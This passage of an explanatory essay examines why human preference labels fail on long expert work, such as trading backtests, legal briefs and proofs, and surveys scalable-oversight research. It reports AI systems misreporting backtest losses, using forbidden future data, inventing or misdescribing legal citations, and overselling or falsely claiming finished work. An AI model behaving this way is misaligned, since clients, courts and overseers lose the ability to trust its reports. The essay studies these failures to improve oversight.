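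In 29 of the 35 deliveries, the system did not supply the trades or prices needed to reproduce its returns. Fifteen used data from after the permitted date or traded before the signal meant to trigger the trade, and 15 contained a different strategy from the one the investor wanted. In one approved delivery, the system bought shares that had recently risen, although the investor had asked for the opposite. Its report gave the largest loss as 19%, but its own figures showed 22%, above the investor's limit of 20%. An LLM judge working from the conversation and report would have accepted 17 of the 35. The program's standards were strict and the systems often ran out of time, but removing the program's two most demanding completeness checks would have allowed only two deliveries to pass.

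An LLM judge that reads the code isn't necessarily better. For *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 pairs of backtests, with the two versions in each pair identical except for a flaw in one. When asked only to audit the code, DeepSeek V4 Flash reported a problem in 35 of the 48 flawed versions and 45 of the 48 sound ones. If it chose between the versions in each pair on that basis, guessing when it had faulted both or neither, it would pick the sound one only 40% of the time. When the researchers listed the eight possible types of flaw and warned that many backtests were sound, the model caught all 48 flaws and faulted none of the sound versions, though it proposed the wrong kind of fix for six of the flaws. The weaker GPT-4o mini, given the same list and warning, still faulted 38 of the sound versions. The flaws were artificial, and no humans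 took the test for comparison.

Even a flawless audit of the code would not show how many strategies had been discarded unless someone had logged them, and it could not show next year's prices.

### Profit as the label

One alternative to preference labelling is to wait and reward the strategies that make money. Profit is hard to fake with good prose, and some kinds of trading produce it quickly. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 3, which some very fast traders may achieve, takes about five months for its average return to reach two standard errors above zero. An ordinary strategy takes 16 years, and other traders may discover the same opportunity and use it up in that time.

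Raw profit also rewards exposure to the market. A policy trained on profits from a year when the market rose would learn to hold more shares, as would one trained by labellers who prefer high returns. Subtracting the market's contribution fixes this but adds noise. In Wang's runs, the standard error of alpha was about 7.2 percentage points for a year of trading, so a real advantage of 3 points a year would take about 23 years to reach two standard errors.

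Waiting does not help much with strategies that make small, steady gains and occasionally suffer a huge loss, like a company selling underpriced earthquake insurance. For example, a strategy might beat a safe deposit by 4 points in a normal year but have a 5% chance each year of losing 90%. On average it would lose 0.7 points a year. Yet in 77% of five-year periods the huge loss doesn't happen, and the record shows gains with almost no variation, which produces a very high Sharpe ratio.

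A sound strategy that gains 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4, makes less profit than the dangerous one in about 67% of five-year periods and has a lower Sharpe ratio in about 77%. If developers turn these results into preference labels, most will favour the strategy that loses money. Collecting more labels does not correct this, because each one records only which strategy did better. A year in which the dangerous strategy loses nearly everything counts for no more than a year in which it wins by two points. Training on the amounts of profit would avoid the problem if the data included enough of these large losses.

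Disasters are rare among individual trades as well. In the second group of agents that Barton and colleagues studied, 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, meaning they were closed automatically because losses had used up the money behind them. Those positions accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Someone who reviewed ten positions at random would have a 72% chance of seeing no liquidations.

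## Legal briefs: the decisive facts lie outside the text

A brief is the written argument that one side in a lawsuit gives the judge. Most of the facts that determine its quality are in other documents, namely the statutes and earlier decisions (which lawyers call authority) that it cites or should have cited. Unlike next year's prices, these facts already exist when a labeller reads the brief. But a labeller could understand every word of a 40-page brief and still not know whether it describes the law correctly.

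### Four questions about a brief

| Question | What a checker has to do | Visible on the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited cases exist? | Look up each citation | Rarely |
| Do they say what the brief claims? | Read the relevant part of each decision | Rarely |
| Does the brief leave out a case that goes against it? | Research the question again | No |
| Is the strategy sound? | Weigh the arguments against the facts, the court and the client's aims | Partly |

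An invented citation can look genuine. One lawyer's brief quoted a decision called *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, with a docket number, a date and two judges' initials. According to the court's *Report and Recommendation*, the docket number belonged to a case with different parties, and neither judge had handled it.

A legal claim can cite a real authority and still be unreliable. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the authority must support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of the case. The paper also counts omitted authority as a failure.

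Each question takes much longer to check than the one before. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases and a labeller has half an hour to check it. Looking up a citation takes one minute, and reading enough of a decision to see what it holds takes 15. The last column assumes that the labeller compares this brief with a sound one and guesses if they find nothing wrong.

| Decisive flaw | What half an hour covers | Detection rate d | Correct labels |
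|---|---|---|---|
| One invented case | 30 of 60 citations | 0.5 | 75% |
| One real case misdescribed | 2 of 60 decisions | 0.03 | 52% |
| One contrary case left out | Nothing on the page to check | 0, unless the labeller knows the case | 50% |

A lawyer who knows the field would do better, but few lawyers know every field, and some decisions are hard to obtain. Free databases of American decisions are incomplete, and commercial ones routinely charge up to $100 per query (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

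### A real case cited for something it does not hold

In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, a lawyer for the US government, filed a brief that he had drafted with an AI tool. The plaintiff, Derence Fivehouse, was challenging a change to the medication that a military health programme covers. He wanted the court to consider documents beyond the official record of the agency's decision, and Renfer opposed this. Condensed, the brief's use of one earlier case went like this:

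In *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal Co.*, the Fourth Circuit confined its review to the record the agency had at the time. The plaintiffs could not name a missing document, and the court refused to presume a gap in the record on speculation alone.

The brief's paragraph is clear and confident, and the case it cites is real. The cited page does discuss agency records, so a labeller who only looked up the citation would be satisfied.

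In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina compared the brief with the *Ohio Valley* decision. *Ohio Valley* states that review is typically limited to the agency's record, but adds that courts have generally been willing to look outside the record in environmental suits of that kind. The first sentence of the brief's paragraph keeps the general rule and drops the exception. The other two sentences have no basis in the decision, which never discusses what makes a record complete.

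The same brief attributed the quotation "[t]he APA does not provide for a broad right of discovery" to another real decision, which does not contain those words. It also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. A reader would have to open the decisions to notice either error.

Suppose a rival brief for the government admits that no decision settles the question and relies on weaker authority. A labeller who doesn't read *Ohio Valley* will probably prefer Renfer's version because it seems to have a precedent for every point.

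The judge found that Renfer's legal contentions were valid even though much of the support for them was invented. As with the faulty proof about √12, a labeller who knew the conclusion was right would have had no reason to suspect the argument.

### How often AI tools get the law wrong

In early tests of commercial research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that a third of the responses from Westlaw's tool contained a hallucination, meaning a false statement or one that the cited source did not support. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of queries, and Westlaw's tool to 41%. Westlaw's answers were also longer, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

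The rate of invented citations has since fallen, but not steadily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the 1.23% rate, and an 87% chance at the 6.57% rate. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both chances.

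Invented cases are the easiest errors to count. To measure whether answers are correct and complete, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, had practising attorneys write 413 research questions, each with a model answer, a list of sources and the criteria an answer must meet. Each question took about four attorney-hours to prepare, which suggests how much work it takes to establish what a good answer must contain. The researchers then tested 13 AI models that could search the web and a database of decisions.

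The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available marks but met every criterion, with valid sources, on only 42.9% of questions. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. Many of the other failed answers left out a particular statute, rule or controlling case. The models were fully correct 20.4% of the time on questions that required reconciling several authorities, compared with 29.9% on the rest.

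One question was whether a haulage company in Virginia could stop paying for two leased trailers whose refrigeration had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one required point. Kimi K2.6 covered every required point but cited no authority. A labeller who didn't know the law could see that Kimi's answer lacked citations, but not what was missing from Claude's.

Models have improved since then. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the live leaderboard for the same test, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on 5 November 2026, with 55.8% of answers fully correct. That percentage appears to cover the 208 questions reserved for testing rather than all 413, so the comparison with 42.9% is approximate.

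Longer assignments, in which a model works through a set of client documents, remain harder. In *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, published by the legal AI company Harvey in May 2026, the best model got 7.1% of tasks fully correct. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1 leaderboard*, which uses a later version of that test, the best model passes 27.1% of tasks.

Lawyers might not meet these strict standards either. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another and were at least as accurate as the lawyers. Preference labelling is difficult here because the labeller has to find what is missing from an answer that is mostly right. The reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320, much of it background that the questions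 did not call for.

### What court sanctions show about checking

Lawyers have strong reasons to check a brief before filing it, since they can lose money, clients or their licence over a false citation. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 1,264 from 2026 alone. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, about 60% of American cases came from people representing themselves and 40% from attorneys.

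In many of the cases involving lawyers, nobody had checked the citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally. After later filings contained more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In October 2026 the court also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

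Formal review procedures do not always catch errors. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of America's leading law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with AI-generated errors. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a secondary review also missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

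Opponents have every incentive to expose mistakes, as Fivehouse did with Renfer's, but they can also miss them. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a fee dispute in Mississippi in which both sides filed invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a decision that penalised a lawyer for fabricated authorities but awarded nothing to the other side, because that side's lawyers had not alerted the court.

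A detection rate can't be calculated from these cases, because the tracker leaves out careful lawyers and false citations that nobody caught. The cases show that a professional can submit or accept a document without opening its sources, even when the check takes a minute and the penalty is severe. Labellers usually have less at stake. The cases are weaker evidence about real decisions that a brief misdescribes, since those take longer to check and a misreading can be a matter of opinion.

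Software could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs, added some AI-written descriptions of decisions, and had AI agents look for the errors. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors and 83.2% of the misdescribed decisions, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were faulty. A different agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were faulty. Real briefs probably contain a smaller share of errors than these excerpts did, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

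The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, and the GPT-5 agent took 15.3 steps on average to check one. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. Even an agent that checks every citation in a brief won't find a case that the brief left out.

### The best evidence for preference labels

Lawyers can often tell which of two documents is better without being able to list the reasons. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this, and it is the strongest study so far in favour of preference labels for expert work.

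The researchers took 30 tasks that resemble the work of large American law firms, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share sale. For each task, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for documents with excellent, good or intermediate analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level, so lawyers mostly saw different documents.

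Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the results. For each task, a lawyer either compared three documents in pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored each against a rubric that legal experts had written. This produced 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgements on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
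| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Preferences did much better than rubrics and took less than half the time. The choice of rubrics may partly explain this, because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Other rubrics might separate the levels better.

The gap between 0.908 and 66.9% comes from pooling. Each pair of levels in each task received 17 preferences on average. If 17 lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 93% of the time. In the study, the pooled preferences put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels in the intended order, or 91%. Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels agreed 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate that independent mistakes would produce. Such mistakes average out, so pooling makes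 preference labels more reliable.

If the lawyers shared a preference for longer documents, averaging their judgements would not remove it. Always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent documents and had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 such pairs.

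| Which document was longer | How often lawyers chose the excellent one |
|---|---|
| The excellent one, as in the original study | 70.3% |
| The weaker one | 43.7% |

The second figure is below chance, so pooling more such judgements would make the overall result less accurate. Yang and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. If both documents were the same length, lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time.

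This does not prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and some of the rewritten documents may have become better as well as longer. The estimate is also imprecise, since it rests on 12 people. Still, the lawyers' success in the main study depended heavily on the better documents tending to be longer.

Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice matched the intended order least often, in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less. The first group had only seven lawyers and the second had three, so the difference may be chance. The senior lawyers may also have cared about something other than the six qualities.

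A more important limitation for briefs is that the instructions for the three levels varied depth, clarity and other features that a reader can largely see on the page. The researchers did not plant invented cases or misdescribed decisions, or remove relevant authority. Most lawyers would not have had time to find such flaws. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer can read about 480 words in 1.9 minutes, but in half of the pairs the longer document had at least about 595 more words than the shorter one. Each lawyer saw the same three documents in several comparisons, so some of the reading carried over, but they clearly had little time to open cited cases. Only two of the 30 tasks involved drafting arguments for or against a motion, the kind of writing that goes into a brief.

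*JudgmentBench* therefore supports using preferences to assess the aspects of legal quality that are visible in the text, including strategy and judgment, which are hard to put into a rubric. It does not test whether lawyers would reject Renfer's paragraph. If invented support made one brief longer and more assured, the habits that worked in this study could lead lawyers to choose it.

### What clients prefer

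Many people who ask an AI model for legal help are not lawyers, and they may also rate its answers. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared advice from ChatGPT-4o with advice from UK lawyers on traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, lay participants rated how willing they were to act on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9, and only some knew who had written it. Across the experiments, participants could tell the two apart to some extent, but still favoured the model's advice.

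*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a study in which law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other law professors and generally preferred the AI's. The paper calls this comparison suitable for the study's educational purpose but a poor test of reliability.

Neither preference is necessarily a mistake. The AI answers may have been clearer, more complete or more accurate, as the comparison of research tools with lawyers suggests. But willingness to act on advice doesn't show that the advice is sound, and a client usually can't find out beforehand.

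Clients may also start from a false belief about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build its answer on such a belief. In one of the tests for *Hallucination-Free?*, Lexis+ AI instead explained that a question rested on a mistaken premise and cited the current law. A client who wanted to hear that they had a strong case might well rate such a correction lower.

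### Why winning is a poor label

Developers could reward briefs from the side that won instead of relying on people's opinions of them, but Yang and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the facts, the law, the judge and strategic choices that the writer doesn't control. A strong brief can lose to a weak one when the law is clearly on the other side.

Suppose that in 80% of cases the facts and law decide the result whatever the briefs are like, and that the better brief is equally likely to be on either side. In the other 20%, the side with the better brief wins 70% of the time. The winner then has the better brief in

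0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54%

of all cases. Even if the remaining 46% were random errors, averaging them out would take about 156 times as many cases as with error-free labels. Each case can take years.

The errors are also unlikely to be random. If wealthy clients tend to bring stronger cases and also hire firms that write in a particular style, a reward model trained on wins would learn to favour that style. Comparing two briefs for the same side of the same case would remove this problem, but the court decides the case on only one of them.

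A brief wins by persuading a judge, so the result also depends on what the judge notices. In the Fivehouse case, the judge wrote that some judges may lack the time and resources to verify every citation, and that not every client can pay a lawyer to examine each case an opponent cites. An invented precedent that nobody catches can help win the case, and training on results would reward a model for inventing it. A trading strategy's profits, by contrast, don't depend on how well the strategy is described.

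## Why the signal is weakest where reliability matters most

Labellers miss errors in proofs, trading strategies and legal briefs for different reasons, but errors in any of the three can do serious harm. If other specialised work is similar, preference labels are least accurate on the tasks where developers most need accurate ones. There are clear exceptions, but several ordinary pressures tend to produce this pattern.

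### How difficulty and stakes come together

Average accuracy can hide unreliable labels on long specialised documents. Suppose a developer has 9,500 labels on everyday requests, 85% of them right, and 500 on long specialised documents, 55% of them right. Overall accuracy is 83.5%. But if a bad specialised document does 100 times as much harm as a bad everyday answer, and we weight each wrong label by that harm, the specialised documents account for 94% of the weighted error, though they make up only 5% of the labels.

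Experts, as well as ordinary labellers, make mistakes on harder tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that PhD holders and PhD students get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. Models may also produce more misleading work on such tasks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, rather than measurements, of AI systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

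In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike expects the gap to widen. AI systems can take on harder tasks as they improve, but the hardest task a person can reliably evaluate stays about the same. Leike, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, expects RLHF to start failing once AI tasks pass that limit.

People tend to seek expert help when a task is too difficult for them and a mistake would be serious, though not all difficult tasks are important. Feedback on the tasks they bring to experts is also often slow. For example, it may take 16 years of returns to tell whether a trading strategy works. This is partly a selection effect, because if mistakes were quick and easy to detect, developers could reward good results directly and wouldn't need a labeller's opinion.

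Automatic checking has a similar effect. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of work that is much easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku. Suppose a program can check 600 of a developer's 1,000 specialised tasks. Labellers are right 80% of the time on those 600 and 55% of the time on the rest, so their overall accuracy is 70%. Once the program takes over the 600, the developer relies on preference labels only for the tasks where they are least accurate. The accuracy of the labels falls to 55%, although the labellers have not got worse and the developer is better off.

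### High-stakes work that is easy to check

Plenty of important work doesn't fit this pattern because it is easy to check. A tenfold error in a child's dose of medicine can kill, but a pharmacist can check the dose against the child's weight in a minute. An invented citation can lose a case, but looking it up also takes about a minute. If a proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step. Conversely, a historian might need weeks to judge two essays on the origin of a folk song, though very little depends on the answer.

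High stakes also attract money for checking. Governments require clinical trials before they approve a medicine, and First Proof brought together thirty specialists to mark 39 proofs. If spending rises fast enough with the stakes, labels on high-stakes work can be better than labels on everyday requests. The signal is still weakest for high-stakes work when finding the decisive error costs more than anyone will pay.

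### What an expert label costs

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, and that some tasks take several hours. At that rate, an expert who spent ten hours on each of two 40-page proofs would charge $10,000 for one label comparing them. Labelling one such pair for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts would cost $330 million. Mathematicians may well charge less than oncologists, but at a tenth of the rate the total would still be $33 million.

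Labels for everyday answers are far cheaper than labels for proofs. If a labeller earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes to compare two everyday answers, a label costs $1. One careful comparison of proofs costs as much as 10,000 of these labels. A developer who wants as many labels as possible, or the highest average accuracy, will therefore spend the budget on easy prompts. This is an inference from prices, because companies rarely publish how they divide their labelling budgets.

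Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that the difficulty is mostly a shortage of time. People could usually work out how good an output is if they spent long enough on it, but they can't do that for every output. Developers have to limit the time spent on each one, and reviewers miss errors too subtle to find within that limit. On this view, experts can still label a few hard cases slowly, and the practical aim is to get better judgements from each hour of their time.

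If experts checking the 40-page proof recognise every error they read and raise no false alarms, the detection rate d is the share of the proof they have time to check. The price of a label is proportional to d, but the information in it is proportional to d², because it takes about 1/d² of these labels to match one error-free label. Information per dollar is therefore proportional to d, which favours slow labelling.

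| Hours spent on each proof | Detection rate d | Price of one label | Labels needed to match one error-free label | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 0.5 | $5,000 | 4 | $20,000 |
| 10 | 1 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

In this example, rushing expert labellers wastes more than it saves. But a slow label still covers only one pair of proofs, and a reward model also needs labels on a variety of proofs. Extra time helps only if it lets experts detect more mistakes. It helps a lawyer who uses it to read the cited decisions, but not a banker judging next year's prices or a reader who can't recognise the mistake. Leike (2024) adds in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can pay for more talented experts only until the tasks become too hard for those experts too.

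Choosing carefully which items people label can save some money. Unell and colleagues did this when estimating how closely an LLM judge's scores track those of human raters. They needed 32.5% fewer human annotations than with a random sample, and saved up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. The method makes it cheaper to compare a judge with experts, but doesn't make the experts more accurate.

### Credence goods

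Buyers of expert services had this problem long before AI. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described credence qualities, which a buyer can't judge even after the purchase. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels much the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy, so can't tell whether the operation was necessary.

Economists distinguish search goods, such as a shirt whose colour buyers can see in the shop, from experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which buyers can judge only after they have eaten it. Credence goods are harder to judge, because buyers often can't assess their quality even after using them. A trading strategy is an experience good, but it may take decades to judge. A legal brief is closer to a credence good, because a client who loses usually can't tell whether the brief or the facts were to blame.

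Competition doesn't necessarily drive out bad sellers when buyers can't tell which sellers are good. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that the label claims. Checking these claims takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. A chatbot user who gives a thumbs-up to medical advice is in roughly the same position.

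Professions deal with this mainly by relying less on the customer's verdict. Licensing exams test doctors on questions with known answers. A second surgeon who won't perform the operation has no financial reason to recommend it. Hospitals send removed appendices to a pathologist, who can see whether they were diseased, so a surgeon who keeps removing healthy ones will eventually stand out. Developers can copy these arrangements by testing labellers on documents with known errors and paying independent experts to examine a random sample of outputs in depth.

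Legal liability is harder to copy. The threat of large damages can deter surgeons from carelessness even if few patients ever discover a mistake. Suppose auditors examine 5% of a model's proofs and catch every bluff among them, while every other bluff scores 1. Bluffing then has a positive average score unless a caught bluff scores below −19, a penalty that a preference label can't express.

### Is checking easier than producing?

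Much of the hope for supervising capable AI systems depends on the idea that judging work takes less skill and effort than doing it. Leike's 2022 essay argues that this is true across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in much less time than the staff spend working.

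Leike's academic example is closer to a long technical document. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. When two committees considered the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, compared with the 62.5% expected if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. As with labellers, the committees could also agree and both be wrong.

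Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on learning from human preferences, also thinks checking is usually the easier task. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. They miss some, but a meaningful chance of detection may be enough to make delegation work. A reviewer who can't follow a piece of work can also ask for a clearer version. Christiano looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

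Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, takes the opposite view, starting with household goods. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any of them, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would reveal faults that make the owner's life worse and would be worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth and Christiano have argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners. The owner feels the cold air but may never notice that the machine also pushes indoor air out of the house, which draws warm air in from outside.

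Another of Wentworth's examples is a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each part has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, the product fails 63% of the time. A worker learns little from this about their own work, because the failure raises the chance that their part was faulty only from 1% to 1.6%. Wentworth also considers a customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor. The customer could use software to check the code against a formal specification, but writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code.

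One reply to Wentworth is that buyers don't need to find the best refrigerator, only one worth the price. This is a fair defence of shopping and of preference labels for everyday answers, but it is less helpful for proofs, where one missed step can leave the whole result unproved.

Christiano's contest shows that a person can confirm a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. A reader who missed the false step in the argument about √12 could also confirm it in seconds once shown it. But Wentworth's buyers have to find the flaw themselves, as does a labeller working alone. Leike accepts that checking may be much harder when somebody has designed the work to mislead. Training a model for a labeller's approval can make its work similarly hard to check, even if nobody intends to mislead.

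Even when an output is easier to check than to produce, checking it may take longer than a labeller has. Reading all 60 decisions cited in a brief might take 15 hours, which is far less than it takes to write the brief but far more than a labeller's half-hour.

### Training strong models on weak labels

Perhaps developers don't need accurate labels on hard tasks. A capable model may already have learned to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, in which case the labels only have to show it which distinction matters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using small models in place of human labellers. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The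 measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the student it trained scores 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap on standard language tasks when it was supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the loss included an extra term that encouraged confident predictions.

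The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. In the 2024 talk, Leike described the curves for that task as mostly flat, meaning that larger students gained little over their small supervisors. Leike called this some evidence that RLHF won't scale, but also pointed out that people differ from small models and can usually still judge a chatbot's answers.

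A student model is more likely to overcome its teacher's random mistakes than consistent ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises theoretical work in which students inherit their teacher's systematic errors unless the structure of the data lets them correct these. Burns and colleagues similarly note that the errors in their own labels depend on the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A labeller who consistently prefers polished proofs makes errors of this kind. Technical fixes have also proved unreliable. In a follow-up to Burns and colleagues, the research group EleutherAI tested several modifications and found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one, another extra term in the loss.

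*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares human researchers with AI agents at training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. On a dataset of chat preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also worked on tests of mathematics and coding. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

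The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring system that held the correct labels. Those labels never entered the training data, but the agents used the scores to choose a method. Developers would have no such scoring system for proofs that nobody has had time to check.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Developers could instead collect accurate labels on tasks that people can judge and hope that the lesson carries over. Hase and colleagues tested this with questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They compared a model trained on easy questions with one trained on hard questions and one given no examples, and tested all three on hard questions:

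gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Training on easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. It could do better than training on hard questions when those cost more to label or had more wrong labels. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each dataset into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. The benefit carried over best to neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse on distant levels than before training. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were mostly poor guides to what the models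 found hard, so tasks that are easy for labellers may not be easy for models.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and found that every method tested also improved results on larger ones, except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained mostly on easy examples struggle with harder ones, but adding some difficult examples at key stages can help substantially. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which reward models trained on easy tasks could generalise to harder ones, even where language models fine-tuned on easy data might not.

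These experiments used fairly short problems with known answers, so it is unclear how far their results extend to a 40-page proof. The choice of easy examples probably also matters. If the plainer proof in a pair is valid, and short enough for the labeller to see why, the pair would help train a reward model to score validity above polish.

### When the expert is the one who is wrong

All these remedies treat an expert's verdict as the standard, but on some tasks models are now more accurate than the experts who set them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and calculation tools, solved 49 of them for an average of $2.33 each.

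The researchers first marked several of the model's correct answers as wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, the model's answers matched theirs. Training on the original solutions would have rewarded the model for repeating the specialists' mistakes.

As models improve, a disagreement between a model and an expert's reference solution becomes more likely to be the expert's mistake. Suppose experts' reference solutions are wrong 5% of the time and a model's answers 2% of the time, and that the two are never wrong in the same way. The expert alone is wrong in about 71% of disagreements, so a developer who always sides with the expert will penalise more correct answers than wrong ones.

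A disagreement also doesn't always mean the model is right. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible. An expert therefore has to investigate each disagreement, which can take far longer than producing the answer did.

Chandra and colleagues could at least see where to investigate, because every answer was a number or a short list of numbers that either matched the reference or didn't. Two long prose arguments provide no such signal. If a labeller wrongly believed that a valid step in one argument was false, they would mark the other argument as better, and the recorded preference would look like any other.

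## What helps: AI critics, debate, rubrics and checks on single steps

A remedy for unreliable labels has to raise the detection rate, d, but some remedies only make labellers agree more often. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a very small example. Four reviewers originally rated a conference paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. When four people rated it with the same AI-written critique in front of them, they gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The closer agreement doesn't show that the second set is more reliable, because the critique may have pulled all four people towards the same number. If the critique left out a flaw, all four may have missed it.

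An AI assistant that reads every page and knows the field can help a labeller find and recognise errors. It can also fetch the decisions that a legal brief cites, but it can't provide the future share prices that would show whether a trading strategy works. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise work they could not reliably judge on their own.

### AI critics

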